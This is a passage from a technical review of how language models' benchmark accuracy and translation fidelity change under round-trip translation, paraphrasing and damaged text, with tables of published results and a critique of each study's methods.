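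BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the returned text that also occur in the original, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for runs of two, three and four words. B lowers the score if the returned text is shorter than the original, and is 1 otherwise.

As with the earlier word-overlap score, the pens question with "half as many again" gets a higher BLEU score (0.84) than the harmless rewording (0.48), and a cut-off of 0.30 keeps both. But "On Monday a store sold 48 pens, and on Tuesday half that number. What is the total?" shares no run of three or four words with the original. Unless the program corrects for missing runs, this version scores zero and the test loses a good question.

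The cut-off removed the two history questions that differed between Chinese and English according to the alignment check, which scored only 0.04 and 0.03. The other 13 MMLU questions it removed may have been mistranslated or just freely reworded. If GPT-4o had answered these 13 originals with its usual accuracy and got every returned version wrong, its drop would have been about 7.5 points instead of 2.9. If its accuracy on them had not changed, the drop would have been 2.7 points. The published figure therefore applies only to questions that kept much of their original wording, so a tester should also report the result without the cut-off.

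### Why accuracy might fall

A drop after a round trip can have at least four causes, each of which needs its own control.

| Possible cause | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Changed meaning | "Half as many" returns as "half as many again" | People solve the returned question and compare the answer with the key |
| Unnatural wording | "A shop sells on Monday 48 pens, on Tuesday the half of it" | An editor improves the style without changing the content |
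| Lost cues | The correct option no longer repeats a telling word from the question | Someone restores only that word |
| Sensitivity to phrasing | "Shop" becomes "store" and the model changes its answer | Someone rewords the original in English, without translation |

Lin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of unnatural wording by having a DeepSeek model rewrite 119 translated questions in more natural Chinese, with instructions to keep the meaning, options and difficulty. For the five models with mostly readable answers, accuracy rose by 2.5 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.1. It rose by 10.3 points on questions that the OpenAI models had all answered correctly in English but at least one had missed in Chinese, and fell by 1.5 points on questions that they had all answered correctly in both languages.

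Lin and colleagues conclude that some questions are more sensitive to translation than others. However, they grouped the questions by whether the models had earlier answered them correctly. Almost any new wording would tend to raise scores on questions a model had missed and lower them on questions it had got right. The difference between the groups is therefore weak evidence about naturalness.

An earlier version of this experiment printed each option label twice, as in "A. A.", because of a formatting error. This error and one model's many unreadable replies created an apparent difference between OpenAI and Chinese models, which disappeared after the error was corrected. Testers who put translated options back into a prompt should check for the same mistake.

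### How much wording alone changes scores

Paraphrasing questions directly in English, without a bridge language, shows how models respond to new wording. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. They left the answer options unchanged and tested 34 models, taking each model's most probable answer.

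On average, models gave more than one answer to 15 to 30% of a benchmark's questions across the original wording and five paraphrases. Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 models did worse, five did about the same and one did better. Even small drops count as doing worse, because scores averaged over thousands of questions vary little between sets of paraphrases.

The ranking of the models hardly changed. Lunardi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. τ was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so fewer than about one pair of models in 20 changed places. It was this high partly because the models varied widely in average accuracy, from 24%, about the level of guessing, to 87%. A five-point change can easily reverse two leading models that are one point apart, but not two models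 40 points apart.

Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones also gave more consistent answers (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models the correlation was negative (−0.51), because some of the weakest kept giving the same wrong answer. Consistency therefore indicates robustness only if the model is also accurate.

Some of the drop may come from faulty paraphrases, which no one checked systematically. Lunardi and colleagues take the orderly increase in distinct answers as paraphrases were added as support for the paraphrases' quality. But the number of distinct answers can never fall when more versions are added, so faulty paraphrases would produce an increase too. They also instructed GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way", which is risky for HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, because its task is to choose the right continuation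 of an unfinished text.

### Flips after a round trip

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, compared round-trip translation with other ways of altering a benchmark. They translated the questions and answer options from English into Chinese and back, then tested ten open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. For each alteration, they measured the share of questions that a model got right both before and after the change, or wrong both times. Subtracting this share from 100% gives the flip rate, shown here for MMLU, the school science questions of ARC-Challenge and the mathematics problems of GSM8K.

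| Alteration | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip translation | 12.8% | 11.5% | 1.5% |
| Typing errors | 7.3% | 8.7% | 13.1% |
| Synonyms | 6.5% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Options reworded, question unchanged | 14.4% | 14.4% | – |
| Options reordered, question unchanged | 18.6% | 15.0% | – |

Reordering the answer options changed more answers than translating the whole question out and back. Rewording the options alone also had a larger effect than the round trip, so much of the round trip's effect may come from translating the options. A test that leaves them untranslated would probably find fewer changed answers. The rate of changed answers does not show whether accuracy rose or fell, because it counts both correct answers that became wrong and wrong answers that became correct.

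Round-trip translation flipped 1.5% of answers on GSM8K, which is surprisingly low given that synonyms and typing errors flipped about 13%. The problems may have come back almost unchanged, and a BLEU score comparing the returned text with the original would help to settle this. Until someone repeats the test with such a check, the low rate is not good evidence that models can cope with round-trip translation in mathematics.

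Sun and colleagues also trained the models on the original test questions to see whether round-trip translation would stop them from benefiting from memorization. After intensive training, 85.2% of the models' results on the original MMLU questions were the same as before training, compared with 86.5% on the round-trip versions. Round-trip translation therefore did little to remove the advantage of having seen the questions. A model that stays accurate after a round trip may still be recalling answers, so round-trip tests need new questions as much as deletion tests do.

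### Why machine-translated text can be easier

Translation can also change clues that a model uses to answer without understanding the text. The argument goes back to Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre's *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (2020). They studied a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Models tend to decide that the second follows when the sentences share many words. If both sentences contain "bought a car" and a translator handles them separately, the phrase may come back as "bought a car" in one and "purchased an automobile" in the other, which keeps the meaning but removes the shared words.

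Artetxe and colleagues trained models on English examples that had been translated into Spanish or Finnish and back. For one model, average accuracy on test sentences machine-translated into English rose from 77.7% to as much as 82.3%. Accuracy on original English sentences did not improve, so the training helped the models handle translated text rather than the task in general.

They also wrote 2,490 new examples in Spanish and had both professional translators and a machine translate them into English. One model trained on original English scored 78.7% on the human translation and 79.0% on the machine translation, and another scored 77.5% and 78.5%. The machine translation was therefore no harder for the models, and possibly slightly easier.

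*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference with newer systems. It tested 25 models trained to give a probability for each possible answer. The models answered the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a language model's translation. The questions came from Belebele and XNLI, a multilingual version of the task that Artetxe and colleagues studied.

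| Test | English | Human translation | Language model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, 13 languages | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| XNLI, 10 languages | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

Average accuracy was higher on the language model's translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant. In Chinese, the advantage was 5.6 points on XNLI but only 0.4 on Belebele, where there was little room for improvement. Du and colleagues suggest that language models stay closer to the English source, which makes their translations easier for other models. However, the experiment used only one language model as translator, and its results can't show whether the advantage comes from closeness to English or from errors in the human translations.

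This test translated the questions in one direction only. It compared machine translation with human translation, and average accuracy on the machine-translated questions was still lower than on the original English. It does not show that a round trip makes questions easier than the originals. But if language models write text that is easy for other models, this could offset some of the accuracy lost when translation changes a question's meaning. A small drop after a round trip would then underestimate the difficulty that the same models have with awkward questions written by people.

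### Comparing three versions of a question

When a model gets a translated question wrong, the translation may be faulty or the model may not understand the language well enough. Plaza, Melero and colleagues investigated this with 1,194 MMLU questions in *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* (2024). GPT-4 answered 69 of them correctly in English but wrongly after Azure Translator translated them into Spanish. In one, Azure translated the correct option, "John Constable", as "Juan Alguacil" ("alguacil" is a Spanish word for a constable), and GPT-4 chose another painter.

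Two experts checked each of the 69 questions and found translation problems in 59. After they corrected these, GPT-4 answered 34 of the 59 correctly but still got the other 25 wrong, so finding a translation error is not enough to show that it caused the wrong answer. GPT-4 may also have answered some of the 34 correctly by chance.

Plaza and colleagues propose, but did not test, a quicker way to find questions that may be mistranslated. The tester translates the Spanish question back into English and asks the model again. If the answer differs from the one given to the original English question, the translation is probably at fault. The tester can also compare the results on the original, Spanish and back-translated versions.

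| Original | In the bridge language | Returned | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Translation out of English |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The model's command of the bridge language |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Translation back, or sensitivity to the new wording |

The published averages from Lin and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison. The Chinese scores below cover all 228 MMLU questions, while the English scores exclude those that failed the BLEU cut-off.

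| Model | Original English | Chinese | Returned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.8% | 78.4% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.6% | 67.4% | 74.2% |

GPT-4o-mini scored about 7 points lower in Chinese than in English, but its score recovered almost fully when the questions were translated back into English. That English text was made from the same Chinese, so the model probably had trouble mostly with reading Chinese. GPT-4o did not recover in the same way, which suggests that the translation or the new wording lowered its score, but a three-point gap is too small to be sure. Results for each question would be more informative than these averages.

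A model can answer the returned question correctly even when the outward translation is wrong, because errors in the two translations can cancel out. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a work on errors in translated manuals for farm machinery, cites evidence that round-trip scores agree well with human ratings of whole translation systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences. A bilingual reader can therefore use the pattern of answers to decide which questions to check first, but still has to find the error.

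### Several rounds and other bridge languages

No published experiment appears to have measured how accuracy on fixed questions changes over several rounds of translation. Studies with other aims have used similar methods. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) uses one round trip through a randomly chosen language, which can be Turkish or Arabic, but it tests embedding models, which do not answer questions. Burkert and colleagues cover many more bridge languages, and Skorobogat and colleagues translate sentences through several languages in sequence, but both test how well the model translates rather than how it answers reworded questions.

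Chinese is distant from English in grammar and script, but current translators handle it well, so the small drops found so far may not apply to a language with much less training text. Researchers could test this directly by translating the same English questions into a close language, a distant one and one with little training text, and back, using the same translator each time. They could score the answers after one, three and ten rounds and have people check the answer key at each stage.

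## What is lost when a model translates a text repeatedly

When the model under test does the translating, the tester scores how much of the original meaning remains after translation back into the original language, without asking the model any questions. In published experiments, the loss of meaning ranges from almost nothing to nearly everything. The loss depends on the bridge language, the model and its settings at least as much as on the number of rounds.

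### One hundred rounds through six languages

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* put English texts through 100 rounds of translation. The researchers took 150 documents of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news from 2024. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 each translated the documents into French, German, Dutch, Vietnamese, Chinese or Thai and back into English. Both models are small by current standards, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the total losses.

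The researchers measured factual loss with FActScore. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as the judge, checking the individual claims in each returned text against the original:

FActScore = supported claims in the returned text / all claims in the returned text.

A score of 1 means that the original supports everything in the returned text, though the returned text may still omit parts of the original. If the pens question returned as "A shop sells pens on Monday", it would score 1 despite having lost both quantities. The score therefore detects invented and altered facts better than missing ones.

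One news item shows how far a text can drift. Llama translated it through Thai.

| Round | What the text reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry driver gets a fine because slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000 |
| 2 | The driver still gets the fine, but for a single stone slab, and the car is worth "up to £50,000" |
| 10 | A bus gets a $50,000 fine because a large rock came off it and made cars swerve |
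| 50 | A bus gets $50,000 in compensation because a rock hit it, and there is an explosion |
| 100 | A small car gets the $50,000 because a rock hit it, and the explosion remains |

The number 50,000 stays in the text through all 100 rounds, but its meaning changes from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation, and the currency changes from pounds to dollars. A program that only compared numbers would miss these errors. By round 50, the text also describes the vehicle that caused the accident as the victim.

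### What the "average gradient" can show

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* summarises the factual loss for each language with an "average gradient", where a more negative number means faster loss.

| Bridge language | Llama, news | Mistral, news | Llama, book summaries | Mistral, book summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 | −0.005 | −0.014 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 | −0.006 | −0.018 |
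| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 | −0.006 | −0.016 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 | −0.009 | −0.031 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 | −0.021 | −0.028 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 | −0.026 | −0.040 |

These values can't be the loss per round, because a loss of 0.040 per round would add up to 4 over 100 rounds, and the score only runs from 0 to 1. The paper gives no formula for the gradient.

In three experiments with longer routes that mixed languages and models, the score ended at 0.04 after 100 rounds. If it started near 1, it fell by about 0.01 per round on average, but the published gradients are −0.034 to −0.038. The score was between 0.054 and 0.075 by round 10, so nearly all the loss came early. The published gradients may give extra weight to those early rounds, so they are safest to use only for ranking conditions measured in the same way.

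Thai was the worst bridge language for both models in all three collections, and French was the best or within 0.001 of the best. The paper links slow loss to languages written in the Latin alphabet, but Vietnamese, which also uses that alphabet, did slightly worse than Chinese with Mistral. The paper's other explanation, that models lose more in languages that were less common in their training data, fits Vietnamese better, but the experiment did not measure how much of each language the training data contained.

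### Mixed models, temperature and stricter prompts

A chain with two models can do almost as badly as the weaker model alone. When the researchers chose Llama or Mistral at random for each translation through Thai, the gradient was −0.035, close to Mistral's −0.038 and far from Llama's −0.018. This is probably because a good translator cannot restore a fact that an earlier one has removed. On average, three rounds in four include at least one translation by Mistral. Through French, the mixed chain did slightly worse than either model alone, although its gradient equals Mistral's when both are rounded to three decimals.

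The longer routes passed through French and Thai in random order. Adding Chinese and German lowered the score after ten rounds from 0.063 to 0.054. This is weak evidence that a greater variety of languages is itself harmful, because ten rounds then took 50 translations instead of 30, and both scores were already close to zero. Adding a third model, Gemma-2-9B, raised the score after ten rounds to 0.075 but made no difference by round 100.

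Temperature had a clearer effect. The researchers had Llama repeatedly translate 30 news documents into French and back at five temperatures. At temperatures near zero, the factual score dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, as expected if most texts had reached a fixed point. At a temperature of 1, the score kept falling throughout.

After 100 rounds of translation, one football story had changed more at higher temperatures. At the lowest temperature, UEFA, the European football body, had fined the English and Irish associations after people booed their anthems. At 0.5, "fined" had become "sanctioned" and the anthems were "insulted". At 0.75, the anthems were "deemed offensive", so the offence came from the anthems instead of the people who booed them. At 1, only unspecified "incidents" before the match remained.

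Stricter instructions also helped. The researchers compared three prompts, again on 30 news documents: a one-line request to translate, their standard prompt asking the model to preserve all the meaning, and a longer prompt that also told it not to add, omit or modify any detail. Llama preserved the most with the longest prompt.

The main experiments used the standard prompt and the models' default sampling, so they probably overstate how much the same models would lose under stricter settings. The temperature test covered only French, the easiest bridge language, so it does not show whether a low temperature would have better preserved the texts translated through Thai. The models also steadily lost facts when asked to rephrase English texts repeatedly while keeping all the meaning.

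### Eight chains of four languages

Skorobogat and colleagues tested much newer models with their Lost in Translation benchmark, published in April 2026. It has 200 short English texts, of which 20% are academic abstracts, 20% are informal and 60% test meaning that depends on context, such as politeness or implication. Each text passes through eight chains, each running through four other languages and back into English, a round of five translations.

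Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the returned text with the original and lists the errors. Minor errors, such as slight awkwardness, cost 1 point. Major errors, which change the meaning, cost 5, and critical errors, such as invented content or a complete loss of meaning, cost 25:

score = 100 − (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors).

A text passes with a score of at least 80, which means that it is broadly usable, though some facts may have been changed or lost. One critical error is enough to fail a text, but a text with four major errors can still pass. If the pens question came back with "half as many again" and the judge called this a major error, the text would score 95, even though the answer had changed.

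The table gives the percentage of texts that passed for three of the 22 model configurations, all without a thinking mode.

| Chain, from English and back | Gemini-3-Flash | Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Russian | 95.0 | 90.5 | 87.5 |
| Romanian, Hungarian, German, Polish | 98.0 | 90.5 | 85.0 |
| Bulgarian, Greek, Turkish, Persian | 98.0 | 86.0 | 71.5 |
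| Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese, Tagalog | 93.0 | 92.5 | 75.0 |
| Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Punjabi | 95.5 | 90.0 | 46.5 |
| Icelandic, Swedish, Finnish, Lithuanian | 95.5 | 61.5 | 51.5 |
| Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic | 78.5 | 60.0 | 1.5 |
| Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani | 40.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

Skorobogat and colleagues class the languages in the first three chains as high-resource, with plenty of training text, and those in the last two as low-resource. Gemini-3-Flash passed 97.0% of texts on the high-resource chains and 59.2% on the low-resource ones. Gemma-4-31B came second on the low-resource chains with 32.0%, and 16 of the 22 configurations passed fewer than 10% there. Both Gemini-3-Flash and Gemma-4-31B passed over 92% of texts on a chain that includes Thai, so the rapid loss through Thai in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* probably reflects weaknesses of older, smaller models more than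 any property of Thai.

The judge also gave each text an overall mark from 0 to 100. On the low-resource chains, GLM-5 in its thinking mode passed on only 18.8% of texts but averaged 54.1, so many of the texts that failed evidently kept part of their meaning.

Informal text was the hardest category, with an average pass rate of 30.8% across all configurations and chains, compared with 61.5% for texts that tested basic logical meaning. Even Gemini-3-Flash had a lower pass rate on informal text (80.3%) than on basic logical meaning (87.5%).

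In the paper's overall results, reasoning helped translation more often than it hurt, although the paper lists as a key finding that reasoning often hurts translation. Across all eight chains, reasoning raised the pass rate in five of seven pairs of otherwise matching models, by 5 to 17 points, and lowered it by about one point in the other two. On informal text, it lowered the pass rate in four pairs, by 1 to 9 points, and raised it in the other three, by 3 to 15 points.

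Temperature may also have affected the scores. Skorobogat and colleagues mostly used the settings that developers recommend, with a temperature of 1 for Gemini, Gemma and DeepSeek and 0.6 or 0.7 for the Qwen models. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* found that more was lost at high temperatures, so some models might lose less at lower settings.

### The correlation with user ratings

Skorobogat and colleagues support their method with a correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and ratings on LMArena, a website where users compare models' answers. The figure comes from round trips through one language at a time, not from the eight chains. The seven languages used were all well-resourced: Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish.

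It also rests on only six model variants, namely Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each with and without thinking. The correlation compares rankings. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then for six models

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 35.

A value of 0.94 means Σd² is 2, so the two rankings differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair. Six of the 720 possible orders match the users' ranking at least this closely, which gives the reported probability of 0.008. Chance is an unlikely explanation if the six results are independent, but results from two variants of the same model may well be similar.

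On the same six variants, scores on a translated mathematics test had a correlation of −0.09 with user ratings, and scores on a regional knowledge test had a correlation of −0.26. This suggests that round trips measure something closer to what users value. Skorobogat and colleagues treat the correlations as showing a direction rather than as standalone tests. The round-trip correlation doesn't cover low-resource languages, where their most striking results are. It also doesn't validate the judge's individual error marks, which no person checked.

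### What kinds of meaning disappear

The experiments show five main types of drift. The idiom example in the table is invented; the others come from the texts above or are simple illustrations of published trends.

| Type | Example | How it can escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The booed anthems vanish from the football story | FActScore checks only the claims that remain |
| Invention | An explosion appears in the lorry story | The new detail fits an accident report |
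| Changed numbers or roles | £50,000 of damage becomes $50,000 of compensation | The digits are still the same |
| Flattened tone | "Ministers may resign" becomes "Ministers will resign" | The topic and the names are unchanged |
| Loss of idiom | "He let the cat out of the bag" returns as a sentence about a real cat | Every word has a plausible translation |

The types often occur together. The lorry story lost its driver, gained an explosion and swapped the culprit for the victim. Skorobogat and colleagues do not publish counts for each type, so their results do not show which is most common.

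Changes in tone are the easiest to overlook, because each one is small and the result reads well. *The Broken Telephone Changes Tone* (2026) followed 600 BBC articles through 12 rounds of translation, with 17 combinations of languages, models and routes. Hedges, words such as "perhaps" that mark a claim as uncertain, became less common, while words that point to evidence or present a claim as established fact became more common. A reader of the final version may therefore mistake a tentative claim for a firm one.

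The articles also became more formal. Formal intensifiers replaced casual ones, and nouns replaced verbs, as when "the council decided" becomes "the council's decision". Active sentences became rarer. Among passive sentences, those that name who acted, as in "criticised by residents", declined disproportionately. After repeated translation, an article can therefore still report an event but omit who was responsible for it. In a news article or witness statement, this omission may matter more than a change of vocabulary.

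### Errors that the return trip hides

As Brislin warned, a poor translation can still yield the original text when translated back. Suppose a model translates "It's raining cats and dogs" word for word into French. The result would puzzle French speakers, who do not use this image for heavy rain. But if the model then translates it word for word back into English, the original sentence returns and the round trip gets a perfect score. The risk is higher when one model makes both translations, because it is likely to translate in the same way both times.

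Skorobogat and colleagues respond to this objection with a second test of 60 difficult sentences, which they also sent through all eight chains. It has 12 sentences of each of five kinds. The average pass rates were:

- 35.3% for idioms and cultural metaphors;
- 37.5% for shifts between formal, casual and technical language;
- 39.2% for words with several meanings;
- 39.9% for sentences whose structure becomes clear only near the end;
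- 54.8% for physical words that describe abstract things, such as "a heavy decision".

The models ranked in nearly the same order on these sentences as on the main benchmark (correlation 0.95). When Skorobogat and colleagues read some of the translations, they found that stronger models often kept awkward wording from an earlier step instead of correcting it. They argue that models follow the instruction to translate faithfully, so errors stay visible in the final English.

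This reply is only partly convincing. The matching rankings show that hard sentences do not distort the comparison between models, but models could rank in the same order even if translating back hid many of their errors. An error can also stay hidden because a model keeps an awkward phrase, as with the literal French sentence about cats and dogs. The benchmark's prompt also includes instructions to use natural, idiomatic language and avoid word-for-word translation, which might encourage a model to repair a clumsy phrase when translating back.

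Measuring directly how often round-trip translation misses errors would require bilingual readers to grade a sample of the intermediate texts without seeing the returned English. The miss rate would be the share of bad intermediate texts that still led to a pass. Using a different system for the return translation could reduce the effect of tendencies shared by both directions, but the score would then measure two systems instead of one.

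### Hard sentences and weak steps

Even when the final English is clearly wrong, it does not show where in the chain the errors arose. Gemma-4-31B's pass rate was 61.5% on the chain through Icelandic, Swedish, Finnish and Lithuanian, compared with at least 86% on the other high- and medium-resource chains. The cause could be any of the four languages, a particular pair such as Finnish to Lithuanian, or the translation back into English. A pass rate of 1% could come from five translations that each preserve 40% of the texts (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01), or from four perfect translations and one that preserves only 1%. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing the languages separately.

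Saba and Skiena (2025), in *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone*, offer a way to separate two causes of a low score. Some sentences are hard for every translator, and some steps of a chain damage every sentence. Their aim was to train programs that rate translations, using chains of 18 translations made from about 115,000 sentences in 36 language pairs. The method first scores every sentence at every step with xCOMET, then makes three calculations:

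1. Average each sentence's scores over all steps, and express the result as zᵢ, the number of standard deviations above or below the average sentence.
2. For each step j, calculate the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of all the sentences' scores.
3. Combine the two into an expected score for sentence i at step j:

rᵢⱼ = μⱼ + zᵢ × σⱼ.

Suppose a sentence is usually one standard deviation below average, so z is −1. Its expected score is 0.76 at a step with a mean of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and 0.58 at a later step with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The mean fell because the whole set got worse between the two steps, and z is negative because this sentence is harder than most.

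Saba and Skiena use r instead of the raw score to train their programs. A tester looking for errors should keep both, because r alone would hide failures like the following. If the sentence actually scores 0.35 at the later step, it is 0.23 below the score expected from its own difficulty and the step's average. That gap points to a specific failure, perhaps a word that this translator cannot handle, so the text is worth reading.

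The researchers also compared chains in which one model did all the translating with chains that rotated between three. On 300 sentences, quality fell fastest with rotation, while the single-model chains declined at first and then levelled off. A new model can change wording that the previous one had stopped changing. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* similarly found a small extra loss when two models shared a chain through French. A test with one model can therefore underestimate the loss in a workflow that uses several.

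The evidence that the trained programs outperform xCOMET is more limited. The best program reached a correlation of 0.604 with human ratings, against 0.514 for xCOMET, but only after further training on human ratings. The best version without that training reached 0.484. A simpler version that gave every sentence at a step the same score was better at telling earlier translations from later ones than the version that allowed for difficult sentences. All the scores come from xCOMET, so they also include its mistakes, such as the near-zero scores it gave some faithful news passages in the study by Kopanov and Atanasova.

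A low mean at step four may reflect damage from steps one to three rather than a weak language, because each translator works on the text it receives. Changing the order of the languages helps distinguish the two causes. If quality drops sharply whenever the text is translated into Lithuanian, whether at the second step or the fourth, Lithuanian is the likely cause. If the drop stays at the fourth step whatever the language, accumulated damage is more likely.

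## Making models and pipelines withstand these changes

When the context doesn't determine a missing letter, a remedy can only improve the model's guess or help it detect the ambiguity. The main remedies act at different points, and the resources each one requires depend largely on where it acts.

| Remedy | How it should help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the text first | The model answers a question in ordinary spelling | An extra step per question; wrong restorations |
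| Reason before answering | The model can compare several readings | Longer answers |
| Train on damaged text | The model learns what common errors stand for | Training time; sometimes lower scores on clean text |
| Read bytes or letters | A missing letter no longer changes the tokens around it | Longer inputs; usually a new model |
| Translate out and back | The translator replaces odd spellings and words | Two translations per question; changed meaning |

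### Rewriting the question before solving it

The simplest kind of restoration is the rewriting instruction described earlier, which Zhuo and colleagues gave to Qwen3-30B. The table adds their GSM8K accuracy (in percent) for heavier damage and for an instruction not to rewrite.

| Damage | No instruction | Told to rewrite | Told not to rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of words shuffled | 71.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
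| 70% of words shuffled | 51.3 | 51.8 | 43.1 |
| 100% of words shuffled | 40.7 | 34.5 | 35.0 |
| Four edits in 30% of words | 48.2 | 48.7 | 47.6 |
| Four edits in 50% of words | 29.5 | 25.3 | 28.1 |
| Four edits in 70% of words | 12.2 | 9.1 | 14.5 |

The half-point gain with the four edits in 30% of words amounts to about seven problems, too few to count as an improvement, and heavier editing led to a loss. Even without instructions, 30% of responses contained a faulty rewrite when 30% of words were edited, rising to 42% when half the words were edited and 49% when 70% were.

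The instruction worked much better against invisible characters. With one invisible character after each visible one, the instruction raised accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and showing the model an example of a rewrite raised it to 78.8%. Llama-3.1-70B gained only 6 points from the instruction but 41 from the example, so an example is worth trying before giving up on rewriting.

### How restoration hides uncertainty

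Suppose a damaged question reads, "A parcel leaves on nday and takes two days. When does it arrive?" Both "Sunday" and "Monday" become "nday" when they lose their first two letters. Without other clues, the two days are equally likely. A model given "nday" can reply with a clarifying question or with "Tuesday or Wednesday". If a correction program first changes the word to "Monday", the model receives an ordinary question and answers "Wednesday" with confidence, which will be wrong half the time.

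A model that sees the damaged text can, in principle, take every possible word into account:

P(answer | damaged text) = Σ P(word | damaged text) × P(answer | word).

A corrector keeps only the most probable word, so it is safer to give the model both the damaged text and the restored version, with the changed words marked. A corrector should also leave numbers unchanged, because context rarely shows what the original number was.

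Zhuo and colleagues show how much a faulty rewrite can change a problem. In the original, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, for a total of 3 bolts. In the faulty version, a robot takes 2 blue balls and half a red one. The solution given is 2.5, rounded down to 2 because the answer must be a whole number.

Lee and Lee found similar errors with KoGEC, a program that corrects Korean grammar and spelling. It turned a badly damaged question about accounting information into a fluent question about information in general. It left other typos unchanged because the damaged syllables looked like normal Korean. Correcting questions with missing final consonants changed the four models' accuracy by −0.8 to +0.2 points. On mathematics problems, KoGEC sometimes returned nothing or repeated itself endlessly, even when the problem was undamaged.

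### What separate correction programs can repair

Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared two spelling correctors on English text with one error in every word. JamSpell is a fast spell checker that looks at three words at a time. The other is a 1.2-billion-parameter version of the language model mT5, which they trained to correct spelling. The scores below measure the overlap of short character sequences with the clean text, and higher is better.

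| Error in every word | Uncorrected | JamSpell | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing letter | 47.0 | 63.5 | 83.2 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 40.0 | 75.5 | 85.8 |
| Letter from a nearby key | 45.7 | 78.0 | 87.9 |
| Repeated letter | 68.2 | 91.7 | 95.0 |

For both correctors, JamSpell and mT5, missing letters were the hardest errors to repair. JamSpell processes more than 10,000 tokens a second on a laptop, while mT5 is much slower and sometimes invents text.

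Whether correction helps depends on the model that receives the text. Correction with mT5 raised the translation quality of older systems by more than 40 points on the 100-point COMET scale when at least half the words had errors. GPT-3.5 translated such text well without correction, and correction made its translations slightly worse. On clean text, correction lowered quality by at most 0.11 points with mT5 and half a point with JamSpell.

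Correction did more harm on posts from Reddit, where only about 2% of English words were misspelled. It lowered the average score of every translation model by at least one point. For one of the models, correction with mT5 improved the translation of 29.2% of posts and worsened 34.5%. Peters and Martins attribute part of the problem to the correctors being trained on other kinds of text. A corrector can easily misclassify slang and unusual names as errors if they were rare in its training text.

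In an earlier test by Belinkov and Bisk, Google's spell checker raised translation scores for misspelled German from 18.6 to 25.0, still far below the 38.7 for clean text. It lowered scores for misspelled Czech from 12.3 to 11.2, probably because the checker often had to choose among many possible word endings.

### Reasoning, warnings and selective reasoning

Lee and Lee also tested remedies that leave the question unchanged. Warning that the question might contain typos made little difference on the exam questions, but it cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy on clean mathematics problems from 34.0% to 18.0%.

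Asking the models to reason step by step helped most, though they could then write up to 1,024 tokens instead of 8. To generate fewer tokens, Lee and Lee used their classifier for detecting typos from hidden states. When the classifier flagged a probable typo in a question, the model reasoned step by step, and otherwise it answered directly. The table shows percent accuracy on the exam questions, first for clean text and then for text with missing final consonants.

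| Model | Direct answer | Always reasons | Reasons if typo suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | 41.9 / 38.9 | 45.2 / 41.5 | 42.6 / 40.6 |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 47.2 / 43.3 | 49.7 / 46.2 | 47.2 / 45.5 |
| A.X-3.1-Light | 49.5 / 45.6 | 57.1 / 51.7 | 49.6 / 48.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 / 46.3 | 53.7 / 47.5 | 50.6 / 46.5 |

Reasoning raised accuracy on both the clean and the damaged questions. For three of the four models, it raised clean accuracy more, so the gap widened. The gain therefore comes mostly from better general problem-solving.

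Selective reasoning narrows the accuracy gap between clean and altered questions, partly because clean questions rarely receive the extra reasoning. A.X-3.1-Light's gap shrinks from 3.9 to 0.7 points, but the model is less accurate on both versions than when it always reasons, so a tester who looked only at the gap would choose the less accurate system.

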